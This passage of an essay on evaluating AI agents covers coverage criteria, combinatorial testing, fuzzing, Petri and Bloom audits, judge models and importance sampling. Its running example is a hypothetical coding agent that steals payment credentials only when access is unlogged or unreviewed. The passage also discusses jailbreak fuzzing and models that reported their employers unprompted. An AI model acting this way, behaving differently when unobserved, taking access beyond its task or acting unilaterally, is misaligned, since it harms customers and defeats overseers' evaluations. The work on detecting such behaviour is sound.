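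Programmers usually add a branch to ordinary software to handle some case differently. Nobody assigns a neuron to a case, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a test can activate a neuron without exercising the behaviour that matters.

### Coverage inside language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on language models, mostly older and smaller ones such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added either inputs with small changes that left the answer correct or inputs with similar changes that made it wrong. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

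Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by an average of only about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless ones, which suggests that coverage is not very sensitive to errors. For models such as BERT, boundary coverage rose by 19.3 percentage points with harmless changes and by 19.8 with harmful ones. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new text, whether or not it caused errors. Plain neuron coverage with a low threshold couldn't rise at all in BERT, because the original inputs had already activated every neuron.

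The criteria did better at measuring variety. On classification tasks, they ranked varied test sets above repetitive ones in 26 of 33 comparisons and identified sets with more kinds of answer in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide how new inputs were generated also helped somewhat. A tester could reasonably use these criteria to avoid running thousands of near-identical prompts, but not to estimate how many failures remain.

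An earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), seems more encouraging. It found significant differences in neuron coverage between ordinary queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. These differences could help detect jailbreaks when a model is in use. But a test set with higher neuron coverage may not contain more jailbreaks, since other unusual text may also activate new neurons. *LeCov* (2024) adds measures of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, and of the model's uncertainty about its answer.

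Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to make coverage specific to safety. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read 100 harmful prompts, then calculated the 64 directions along which this activity varied most. For a new prompt x, the activation of direction j is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the internal activity for the prompt, μ is the average over the 100 harmful prompts, and v_j is the direction. The simplest of their six criteria is the share of directions in which at least one test prompt exceeds a threshold. The others count levels of activation, pairs of directions and clusters of similar prompts.

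They compared these new criteria with five based on neurons, on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Adding harmless instructions to a set of harmful prompts raised coverage under the neuron criteria by an average of 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another. Under the new criteria, coverage on the first benchmark rose by less than 1%. Adding successful jailbreaks on the second benchmark raised coverage by 18% under the new criteria and 13% under the neuron criteria. Individual criteria were less reliable. Under the simplest one, adding more ordinary harmful prompts on the first benchmark raised coverage slightly more than adding successful jailbreaks did.

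Wei and colleagues designed the criteria to ignore harmless prompts. This makes sense for jailbreaks but hinders evaluation of the coding agent, which steals while working on harmless requests such as "fix the checkout page". A test set could contain thousands of tasks with unlogged credentials and gain almost no coverage from them. The directions also come from previously collected harmful prompts, so full coverage means only that the tests resemble known kinds of harm.

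Internal features can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as legal language or a programming error. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines a feature as covered if it appears in a set of data, and uses the missing features to decide what new data to generate. An evaluator could look for gaps in a test set in the same way.

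It is easy to cover nearly all the features near the model's input. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that on the order of 10,000 prompts activated over 99% of features in several first-layer autoencoders. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, where features tend to be more abstract, because some features are very rare or never activate. An evaluator can't easily tell which uncovered features are dead and which would activate on a prompt not yet tried.

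The list of features may also be incomplete. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can't reliably recover a concept that was absent or extremely rare in the activity it was trained on. If that activity came from ordinary coding tasks, "a credential that I can take without leaving a record" may have no feature of its own. The test set could then cover every feature and still contain no such task, just as the tests of "A and B" covered everything except the missing C.

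Evaluators can avoid the model's internals and measure coverage of what it has to do. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) takes the requirements stated in a prompt and looks for the ones that no test checks. A language model calculates how surprising a test T is, given all the requirements. It then repeats the calculation with extra emphasis on one requirement, R_i. The test covers that requirement if

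H(T | emphasis on R_i) − H(T | all requirements) < τ

where H measures the surprise and τ is zero or a negative number. In other words, drawing attention to the requirement has to make the test less surprising. If the agent's instructions include "use a payment credential only when the task calls for it", this method could reveal that none of the company's tests checks the rule. It can't reveal a rule that the company left out of the instructions.

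### Six tests for ten factors

The evaluator can also list the circumstances that might affect the agent and test them in combination. Ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations. Testing all of them may be impractical, but many failures in ordinary software depend on only a few factors at once. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). One or two factors were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed more than six.

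Combinatorial testing makes use of this by covering every combination of two factors, or of three or four, instead of every combination of all ten. For pairs, six tests are enough. The table below shows such a set for the coding agent:

| Factor | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment credential within reach | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
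| File access unlogged | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Network access open | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| No human review | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Task mentions payments | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Large codebase | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Deadline in the prompt | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Existing tests fail | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Long session | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
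| Prompt not in English | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Test 1 has "no" for every factor. Each factor has "yes" in a different set of three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. The sets for any two factors must overlap, because five tests are too few for two separate sets of three, so both factors are "yes" in some test. The sets also differ, so each factor is "yes" in some test where the other is "no". Both are "no" in test 1. The six tests therefore contain all four combinations of any two factors.

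The agent's trigger condition combines the first two factors in the table, and tests 2 and 3 contain both. Since the agent takes the credential in half of such tasks, running each test once has a 75% chance of exposing the theft, if the test oracle can detect it. The company's evaluation of 10,000 randomly drawn tasks had a 0.5% chance of containing at least one theft. The improvement comes from the evaluator's decision to put logging on the list.

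Suppose that a more cautious variant of the agent takes the credential only if the original two conditions hold, network access is open, and no human will review its work. Test 2 meets every condition except the absence of review, test 3 meets every condition except open network access, and no test meets all four. The company could run the set a thousand times, with 100% coverage of pairs, and never see the agent take the credential. Of the 210 ways to choose four factors from the ten, 135 (64%), including this one, never have all four factors set to "yes" in the same test.

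A stronger criterion would solve this problem. A known set of 24 tests covers every combination of settings for any four of the ten factors, so at least one test would meet the cautious agent's conditions. Running each test ten times, for 240 runs in all, would leave at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the theft. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors. Nine tests are enough to cover every pair among 50 factors, by the same construction.

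The hard part is listing the right factors. If the evaluator leaves out logging, every test will probably use the company's normal setting, which is to log file access. The agent then behaves well in all of them, and adding more tests of the same ten factors won't help. A language model's behaviour might also depend on a phrase, a tone or the order of events, each of which can vary in far more than two ways. Kuhn's limit of six factors comes from faults in ordinary programs, so there is no strong reason to expect it to hold for a disposition learned in training.

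### Scenarios for vehicles

Developers of automated cars face a similar problem, and they often describe driving as a set of scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in ahead. For that scenario, a tester could divide the car's speed, the difference in speed between the two vehicles and the size of the gap into ten bands each, then add three kinds of weather and three levels of light. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 3 × 3, or 9,000 cells. Scenario coverage is the share of cells with at least one test, and a simulator can run tests in all of them without putting anyone at risk.

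Even a full table is limited evidence of safety. One successful test can represent a whole cell only if the car behaves the same way throughout it, which is the uniformity assumption from the previous section. The percentage of cells covered doesn't measure the crash rate, because a cell that traffic enters every hour counts the same as one it enters once in a billion miles. None of the 9,000 cells includes a mattress falling off a lorry, because they all describe a vehicle cutting in.

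Much of the research is therefore about finding scenarios that nobody has listed. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies of corner cases, the rare and risky situations that automated cars may handle badly. About 80% of the studies identify or generate such cases. Those that identify them usually combine a simulator with a search algorithm that looks for settings in which the car fails. Shimanuki and colleagues report that this work is fragmented and lacks standard benchmarks, and that the leading companies keep much of their method secret. So when a company says it covered all its scenarios, outsiders often can't check which scenarios it listed.

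Car makers know many of the variables that matter, since speed, distance and friction affect every vehicle. A company testing an AI agent has to guess some of them. It can start with records of past incidents and the permissions it gives the agent, but it might not learn from either that the agent behaves differently when its access isn't logged.

### Reading the gaps

Coverage is most useful to the company as a description of the evaluation it has already run. Suppose that a payment credential is within reach in one task in 1,000, that file access is unlogged in one task in 1,000, and that the two are independent. They then occur together in one task in a million, as in the running example. An evaluation of 10,000 tasks would contain about ten tasks with each factor. A coverage report on single factors would show that the evaluation included both, but a report on pairs would have a 99% chance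 of showing that no task combined them.

The 100% pass rate does not show that zero. Once the company sees it, an engineer can construct the missing task in an afternoon and run it ten times, and the agent will almost certainly take the credential at least once. Random testing would need the 6 million tasks calculated earlier.

If the agent passes these runs as well, the company can fill in the cell, but it still can't calculate a failure rate from the coverage table. Six clean tests drawn at random from real use would show only that the failure rate is below 39%, with 95% confidence. The six tests for ten factors don't support even that, because the evaluator chose them for variety and they don't represent real use. A bound would again require the operational profile, including how often each combination occurs and how much the agent's behaviour varies within it.

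A customer can use the gaps in a coverage table without any of these numbers. The payments firm from the first section knows that its files often contain credentials the agent could come across, and it can check whether its servers log access to them. If the company published its coverage table along with the pass rate, the firm could see that nobody had tested the agent under those conditions and ask for that test before giving the agent access.

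## Fuzzing and what it can say about failures not yet found

A coverage table contains only the conditions someone thought to list. Fuzzing relies less on such a list because a computer generates very many inputs, most of which no tester would have thought of, and checks whether any cause failures. It has found tens of thousands of bugs in ordinary software and has also led to a method for estimating how much a test has not yet found.

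### Random characters and Unix

In the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line, and rain on the line added stray characters to his commands. To his surprise, these crashed standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They used a program named fuzz to generate streams of random characters, which they fed to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of Unix. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version, although some versions had been through commercial product testing.

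A utility failed the test only if it crashed or ran forever. Its output didn't matter, so the testers needed no specification of what each utility should do. A script could detect crashes by looking for the file Unix leaves after each one.

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. Suppose an image reader checks the first four bytes of a file and rejects it unless they match a fixed signature. A random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing this check, so random testing would almost never run the code after it.

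### The loop

Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) and LibFuzzer, get past such checks by using feedback from the program. They start with a collection of sample inputs, known as seeds, and repeat five steps:

1. Choose a seed from the collection.
2. Mutate it, for example by changing bytes at random places.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the run reached something new in the program, add the input to the collection.
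5. If the program crashed, save the input and report it.

For the fourth step, AFL adds small probes to the program that record which branches each input takes. It keeps an input that takes a new branch, or that takes an old branch sufficiently more often than before.

Suppose the image reader compares the signature one byte at a time, with a separate branch for each comparison, and stops at the first mismatch. An input with the right first byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. If the fuzzer always mutates the input it kept most recently, and each mutation sets one of the four bytes to a random value, the next correct byte takes about 1,000 attempts. The whole signature takes about 4,000 attempts, compared with 4.3 billion for random files.

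The loop works well partly because each run takes little computation. By 2018, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 open-source projects. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google's fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

Crashes are also easy to recognise, and testers can make more failures cause crashes. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe sanitizers, which add checks to a program. A program that reads slightly past the end of a list may otherwise keep running and appear to work normally, but a sanitizer stops it at once.

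A crash oracle still misses a great deal. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes such oracles as sound but not complete, which means that a crash is a real failure but many failures cause no crash. A calculator that answers 5 to 2 + 2 would pass. (Barr and colleagues, quoted in the first section, use "sound" for an oracle that accepts only correct behaviour, and a crash oracle isn't sound in that sense.)

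### Counting the kinds seen once

A fuzzer that runs for a week without a crash provides some evidence, but testers had no good way to measure how much. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, and the number of species caught only once gives an idea of how many were missed. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. An input that crashes belongs to a different species from one that follows the same path without crashing.

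The estimate comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine. Let n be the number of inputs so far and f₁ the number of species seen exactly once. The probability U that the next input belongs to an unseen species is then about

U ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, we can pick one of the n inputs at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been a discovery if no other input belonged to its species, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

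The algebra says the same. If a species has probability p_i, it appears exactly once in n inputs with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all species gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives

E[f₁] / n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

Each term on the right is the chance that one input belongs to species i and none of the other n − 1 inputs do. So the sum is the chance that the nth input belongs to a species not seen before. The tester doesn't need to know how many species there are or how common each one is.

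Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 conversations with a language model by kind of behaviour and finds 12 kinds that appear only once. Then U is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so the evaluator can expect a new kind about once in every 830 further conversations.

Böhme's own example is a week of AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | Expected wait for a new path |
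|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | about 1.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 in 10 million | about 15 minutes |

AFL found no crash in the whole week. A first crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most U. Böhme offers this as an answer to Dijkstra's maxim, arguing that testing can show the absence of bugs with likelihood 1 − U. That wording is too strong, because 1 − U is the chance that the next input reveals nothing new. It supports a claim about how often failures occur, and a program with a small U could still be certain to contain a bug.

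For a failure the tester can name in advance, such as theft, the failure-free bound from 10,000 clean conversations is tighter, at 0.03%. The Good–Turing figure covers all unseen kinds of behaviour together, including those nobody has imagined, as long as the evaluator would recognise them as new. But it is only an estimate. Chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 kinds seen once instead of 12, and if no kind had been seen exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which no finite test can justify.

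The coding agent's true theft rate is 5 in 10 million tasks, 2,400 times lower than the estimate of 0.12%. The estimate is correct as an upper limit, but the company would probably get about the same figure for an agent that never stole anything.

The figure also depends on how the evaluator defines a kind. For AFL, the program determines which path an input takes, but conversations have no such natural unit. If every difference in wording makes a new kind, all 10,000 conversations appear once and U is 100%. If the evaluator sorts them into 20 broad topics, each topic will probably appear many times and U will be zero. Neither figure depends on whether the agent steals. A single task can also show several kinds of behaviour, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) allows for test inputs. In that case f₁/n estimates the average number of new kinds per task, which may be higher than the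 chance of seeing at least one new kind.

Finally, U describes only the inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations, in the proportions it generates them. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. Even for the code it does reach, the chance of a crash on the next mutated image differs from the chance of a crash on the next image a user opens. To estimate the second from the first, a tester would need the operational profile.

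### When the search changes the odds

Good–Turing assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, as if the biologist always used the same trap in the same place. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design. In the signature example, a mutation changes only one byte, so a mutant of a file with no correct bytes cannot pass the check. Once the fuzzer has a file with three correct bytes, a mutant of that file has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. An estimate made at the start could not have accounted for the code behind the check.

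The count of paths seen once, f₁, is also misleading. When AFL finds a rare path, it keeps the input and mutates it many times, and many of the mutants follow the same path. The path is therefore seen again almost immediately, whereas under purely random sampling that might have taken days. This lowers f₁ and therefore the estimate, even if just as many paths remain undiscovered.

After ten minutes of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, AFL had covered 70.5% of the statements. An extrapolation of the kind used in ecology predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% in another five minutes. It reached 83.3%, and Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling. Most of his other forecasts were within one percentage point, and in 2018 he thought the estimators coped reasonably well with the bias from adaptive sampling.

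Fuzzers that use coverage feedback are usually called "greybox" fuzzers. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) proposed a new way to estimate the risk that remains after a campaign and found that existing methods significantly underestimate it, according to the literature review in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). A tester who stops as soon as the older estimate falls below an acceptable level will therefore tend to stop too early.

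Later work has concentrated on better stopping rules. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, distinguish the chance that the next run finds a new bug from the chance that it finds anything new, whether a bug or more coverage. The second chance is at least as high as the first, so a tester can stop when an estimate of the second falls below a threshold. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, predict how fast a campaign will keep reaching new code, so a tester could plan to stop when it finds, for example, fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. These methods help testers decide when a fuzzer is no longer useful, but they don't estimate how often users will encounter failures.

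An evaluator who lets an auditing model follow promising leads has the same problem. If the auditor spends 500 conversations on variations of one odd reply, that reply no longer counts as a kind seen only once, and the estimate falls even though the evaluator has learned little about the rest of the tested model's behaviour.

### The price of the next bug

Böhme and Falk analysed more than four years of processor time in which two fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, tested almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again.

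The reason is the same uneven distribution of faults that Adams found in IBM's software. Suppose a program has one bug that appears on 1 in 1,000 inputs, another on 1 in 10,000, another on 1 in 100,000 and so on. A tester who runs ten times as many inputs will typically find one more bug. Finding the first three again ten times faster also takes ten times as many machines, but those machines speed up the search for all three.

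Böhme and Falk calculate that 512 machines could produce in under a minute the crashes in 166 fuzzing campaigns that took one machine almost six hours. But for Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, 64 machines would cover no more of the program in 45 minutes than 8 machines would. Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer normally and divided the recorded times by the number of machines, rather than running hundreds of machines. This assumes that machines can share their finds instantly, so real campaigns would need more machine time.

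They illustrate the consequences with an invented case. Google's 25,000 machines stop finding bugs in its software, so it runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more bugs and fixes them. To find another five in a month, an attacker would need about 250 million machines. At that rate, each new bug takes about two and a half times as many machines as the one before. This helps a software company, because an attacker faces the same increase.

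It is less comforting for the company behind the coding agent, because its customers' ordinary use also tests the agent, at no cost to the company. They send the agent 100 million tasks in its first month, 10,000 times as many as the evaluation contained. If the agent had one bad disposition at each power of ten, like the program above, the company could expect ordinary use to reveal about four that the evaluation had missed, provided anyone noticed them. To find them first, the company would have to run a similarly large search or choose its tasks better than at random.

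Once the company has found a task in which the agent steals, it can easily save that task and rerun it on every new version. If a new version doesn't steal when given the task, this is evidence that the repair worked, but not evidence about dispositions the company hasn't discovered.

### Petri, Bloom and the same loop

People who test language models adopted the fuzzing loop fairly directly. GPTFuzzer, a 2023 system modelled on AFL, started with human-written jailbreak prompts, had a language model rewrite them, and added the successful rewrites to its collection. Newer tools look for a wider range of misconduct and usually test whole conversations instead of single prompts.

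Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. A researcher writes a short seed description of a situation, such as an assistant that finds evidence of fraud while summarising documents. The auditor plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. The first release came with 111 seed descriptions, and the current version has over 170, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

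Petri is meant for exploration, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour that a researcher specifies. One model works out what the behaviour involves and writes scenarios that might produce it, another acts them out with the target, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears, from 1 to 10. The result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The researcher can set how varied the scenarios are, and at one setting, 50 tests consist of ten separate scenarios plus four variations of each.

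| Step | AFL | Petri and Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a seed | A sample file | A written description of a situation or a behaviour |
| Mutate it | Random changes to bytes | A model writes variations and adapts to the target's replies |
| Run it | The program reads the file | The target holds a conversation, often with simulated tools |
| Keep what is new | Automatic, when the input reaches new code | Mostly up to the researcher, who reads transcripts and revises the seeds |
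| Report failures | A crash | A score from a judge model |

Anthropic's trial of Petri on 14 models found that some tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A researcher with a fixed list of tests might well not have included a harmless case like that.

The most useful evidence about Bloom's reliability comes from planted behaviours. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, hid the instructions from the tester and the judge, and compared these models with ordinary ones. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much as the instructed one. Software testers check their test suites in the same way, using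 mutants, which are copies of a program with deliberately planted faults. *Mutation Analysis* argues that the number of mutants a testing campaign fails to detect ranks programs by how many faults testing has left in them.

These behaviours were easy targets because the models had instructions to show them, and none depended on a condition that arises once in a million tasks. Even so, the results varied with the model doing the testing. When GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, one planted trait raised the target's average score by only about one point, compared with about six when other models did. A company that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was nearly absent.

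### A judge instead of a crash

A crash means much the same thing in every program, but misconduct depends on the situation, so somebody has to decide whether each transcript contains it. There are so many transcripts that only a model can practically do this. Anthropic warns that its judge can miss subtle misconduct and flag harmless behaviour. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Contrary to the explicit rules, judges also sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, apparently because something else in it deserved attention. Adding scales such as "disappointing behaviour" made this less common.

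When failures are rare, even a very accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the company has a judge check all 100 million tasks in a month, and the judge flags all 50 thefts but also one in every 1,000 harmless tasks. That makes about 100,000 false alarms, or 2,000 for each theft. If a person needs five minutes to check each flagged task, the company needs about 50 full-time reviewers.

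For half the flags to be genuine, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about 5 in 10 million, the same as the theft rate. A second judge with the same accuracy could cut the 100,000 false alarms to about 100, but only if the two judges made their mistakes independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would.

Checking the judge takes a lot of data too. By the rule of three, showing that it flags at most one harmless transcript in 1,000 takes 3,000 hand-labelled harmless transcripts without a false alarm. Showing that the rate is at most 5 in 10 million takes 6 million such transcripts. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and their best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with the human scores. That correlation is reasonable support for using the judge to compare models, but even 40 correct verdicts out of 40 would only limit its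 error rate to about 7%.

Missed thefts weaken the failure-free bound as well. If a judge detects a fraction d of thefts and reports none in n tasks, the bound becomes 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. If the judge detects half of them, the bound doubles. If the judge is given only the finished code, d may be close to zero, so a record with no reported thefts gives no useful bound.

False alarms matter much less in tests the company constructs. In 1,000 tasks with an unlogged credential, the agent would steal about 500 times, and the judge would wrongly flag at most about one of the other 500. The judge is therefore accurate enough for these tests, even though false alarms make it useless for monitoring ordinary traffic.

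In such tests the company often doesn't need a judge. A test environment can record every use of a planted credential, just as a sanitizer turns a silent memory error into a crash. Whoever wrote the task knows whether it called for the credential, so the record is enough to identify a theft. The recorder has to be invisible to the agent, though, because the agent steals only when it believes no log exists. And someone has to think of credentials before planting one, so this oracle doesn't detect kinds of misconduct that nobody foresaw.

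A judge's errors cause more trouble in an automated search. A tool that tries thousands of variations and keeps the highest-scoring ones will collect real misconduct, but also transcripts that the judge wrongly scores as misconduct. Fuzzing has less of this problem because a tester can usually rerun a saved input and watch the program crash. Anthropic recommends that people review a sample of Petri's transcripts before running larger tests.

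### New conversations may be no closer to the failure

Petri's published trial produced 555 transcripts for each target model. AFL ran that many inputs on the image library in less than half a second, and it ran 63.6 million in its first 12 hours. At ten minutes each, that many coding-agent tasks would take about 1,200 years to run one after another, or about six weeks with 10,000 agents running at once.

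Testing also takes more runs because a model may behave differently when it gets the same task again. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave stable results, but results for those in the middle could change from run to run. A tester who runs each scenario once will therefore miss some that sometimes produce the behaviour.

Fuzzing can work even when most runs are wasted, because the few that reach new code usually help the fuzzer get further. A faulty line behind four checks can only run after the program has passed all four, so every check passed is progress. When testing an AI's dispositions, there is no guarantee that a new input is progress toward a failure. A conversation in Welsh about tax law may be new by any measure, including the neuron coverage described in the previous section, without being any closer to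 a theft.

The judge's score could sometimes guide the search better. If a scenario gets a middling score and a small change could tip it either way, variations on it are a good place to look for failures. This works for behaviours that appear by degrees, such as flattery. But the coding agent's score stays at 1 unless a credential is within reach and access is unlogged. Meeting only one of these conditions doesn't change the score, so the score can't guide a search towards the failure. Similarly, when an image reader compares all four bytes in a single step, a file with three correct bytes gets no further than a file with none.

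Whether Petri would find the theft therefore depends mainly on the seeds. The tool could expose the behaviour within minutes if a researcher writes "the agent finds a payment key in a folder where nobody logs access", but it might never do so if the seeds mention only ordinary programming. Anthropic said in October 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying those that people supply. Newer models may do better. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* asks users to cite Bloom's results together with the full configuration that produced them. That advice is essential for a claim of absence, because a score of zero applies only to the scenarios developed from those seeds.

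The simulated tools are another weak point, since a target may detect that they are artificial. Anthropic addressed this in Petri's third version with an add-on named Dish. According to PyPI's *Dish* page, it runs the audit inside the real software of coding agents such as Claude Code, with their own instructions and tools. This should make the test much more relevant to a disposition that depends on how files and logs are set up.

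These tools work best once someone has a first example. After seeing models report their employers, Anthropic's researchers varied four circumstances that might matter, one at a time. Models were more likely to act when they were working autonomously towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing, and less likely when the organisation's leaders appeared not to be involved. If a customer reported one stolen credential, the company could use that task as a seed and vary the type of credential, the wording of the request and the logging. A few hundred runs would be enough to show that the thefts stop when logging is on, which 100 million ordinary tasks a month had not revealed.

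## Sampling the dangerous cases more often and extrapolating to rarer ones

Once a company knows that its coding agent has stolen a credential once, it can write hundreds of similar tasks, and the agent will steal in about half of them. The failure rate in service is much lower, because users very rarely send such tasks. Testers can calculate that rate from the test results by importance sampling, in which they run the dangerous cases far more often than they occur in use and give each failure correspondingly less weight.

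### A weight for every test

Let p(x) be the probability of task x in real use, as given by the operational profile, and let q(x) be its probability in the test. The tester draws N tasks from q and sets f(x) = 1 for a failure and f(x) = 0 for a success. The estimated failure rate in real use is

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each test result is weighted by p(x)/q(x), the probability of task x in use divided by its probability in the test. If a task is a thousand times as common in the test as in use, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because q(x) times the weight is p(x).

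Suppose that the company runs 400 tasks, each with a 50% chance of containing an unlogged credential. In real use, one task in a million contains one, so the weight of such a task is 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million. About 200 of the tasks contain the credential and the agent steals in about 100 of them. The estimate is then

100 × 0.000002 / 400 = 0.0000005

which is the true rate of 5 in 10 million. The number of thefts has a standard deviation of 8.7, so the relative error is near 9%. To get the same accuracy from ordinary tasks, the company would need about 267 million of them.

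If all 400 tasks included the credential, the error would fall to 5%. But the company would then be assuming that the agent never steals in any other kind of task, because the formula is correct only if q gives a nonzero probability to every task on which the agent can fail. The ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its frequency in use, so constructing it would require knowing all the failures in advance.

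The company also has to know p. If unlogged credentials are ten times as common as it thinks, its estimate will be ten times too low, however many tests it runs. Opportunities are easier to count than thefts because a program can search task files for credentials and check the logging settings without assessing what the agent did. A month of traffic contains about 100 such tasks, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 20%.

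### Zero, with no margin of error

Now suppose that the evaluator hasn't thought of logging, and that all 400 tasks record file access. The agent never steals, so the estimate is zero. The margin of error is also zero, because testers usually calculate it from how much the weighted results vary within the sample, and all 400 results are zero. Four hundred clean tasks drawn from ordinary use would at least have given an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate.

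Including the trigger only occasionally doesn't help much. If one test task in 1,000 contains an unlogged credential, an evaluation of 400 tasks has an 82% chance of finding no theft, which gives an estimated rate of zero. If it finds any, the estimate will usually be 2.5 in a million, five times the true rate. The company runs only one evaluation, so it can't rely on the estimates averaging out to the true rate over many.

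A more troubling case is an agent with a second bad disposition that the evaluator doesn't know about. Suppose the evaluator knows that the agent steals payment credentials, but not that it also steals database passwords in one task in 100,000. The true failure rate is now about 105 in 10 million. The roughly 200 ordinary tasks in the evaluation have only a 0.2% chance of including a password theft. Otherwise, the company will report a rate of about 5 in 10 million with an error of 9%, when the true rate is 21 times higher. Because this estimate looks like a careful measurement, it may raise less suspicion than an estimate of zero would.

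### Traffic with more bad drivers

Researchers on automated cars use the same idea in simulators, where it is called accelerated evaluation. They have an advantage over the coding agent's company, because other people have recorded a great deal of ordinary driving. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a traffic simulation calibrated on such records, and a second version makes hazards more frequent. Each hazard has a condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 metres per second slower, the driver may fail to react and run into it.

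When a crash needs several unlikely events in a row, their weights multiply. Suppose a driver cuts in aggressively on one occasion in 1,000, and a following driver fails to brake equally rarely. If the simulator raises both rates to one in ten, a crash that needs both events happens 10,000 times as often, so each simulated crash counts as a ten-thousandth of a crash. Sun and colleagues show a collision of this type, in which a vehicle cut in and the automated car braked to a stop, then pulled away so cautiously that the vehicle behind hit it. Simple tests of cutting in could have missed this collision because the car avoided the vehicle that cut in.

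It is hard to decide which hazards to make more common and when. Making every hazard more common all the time would fill the simulation with crashes that hardly ever happen, and their tiny weights would contribute little to the estimate. TeraSim uses dense reinforcement learning, which Shuo Feng and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023 (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). A learning algorithm adjusts the probability of each hazard to the traffic around the test car, and it learns only from the moments that matter for safety. Sun and colleagues put the speed-up at between 1,000 and 100,000 times. If that applied to fatal crashes, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 simulated miles.

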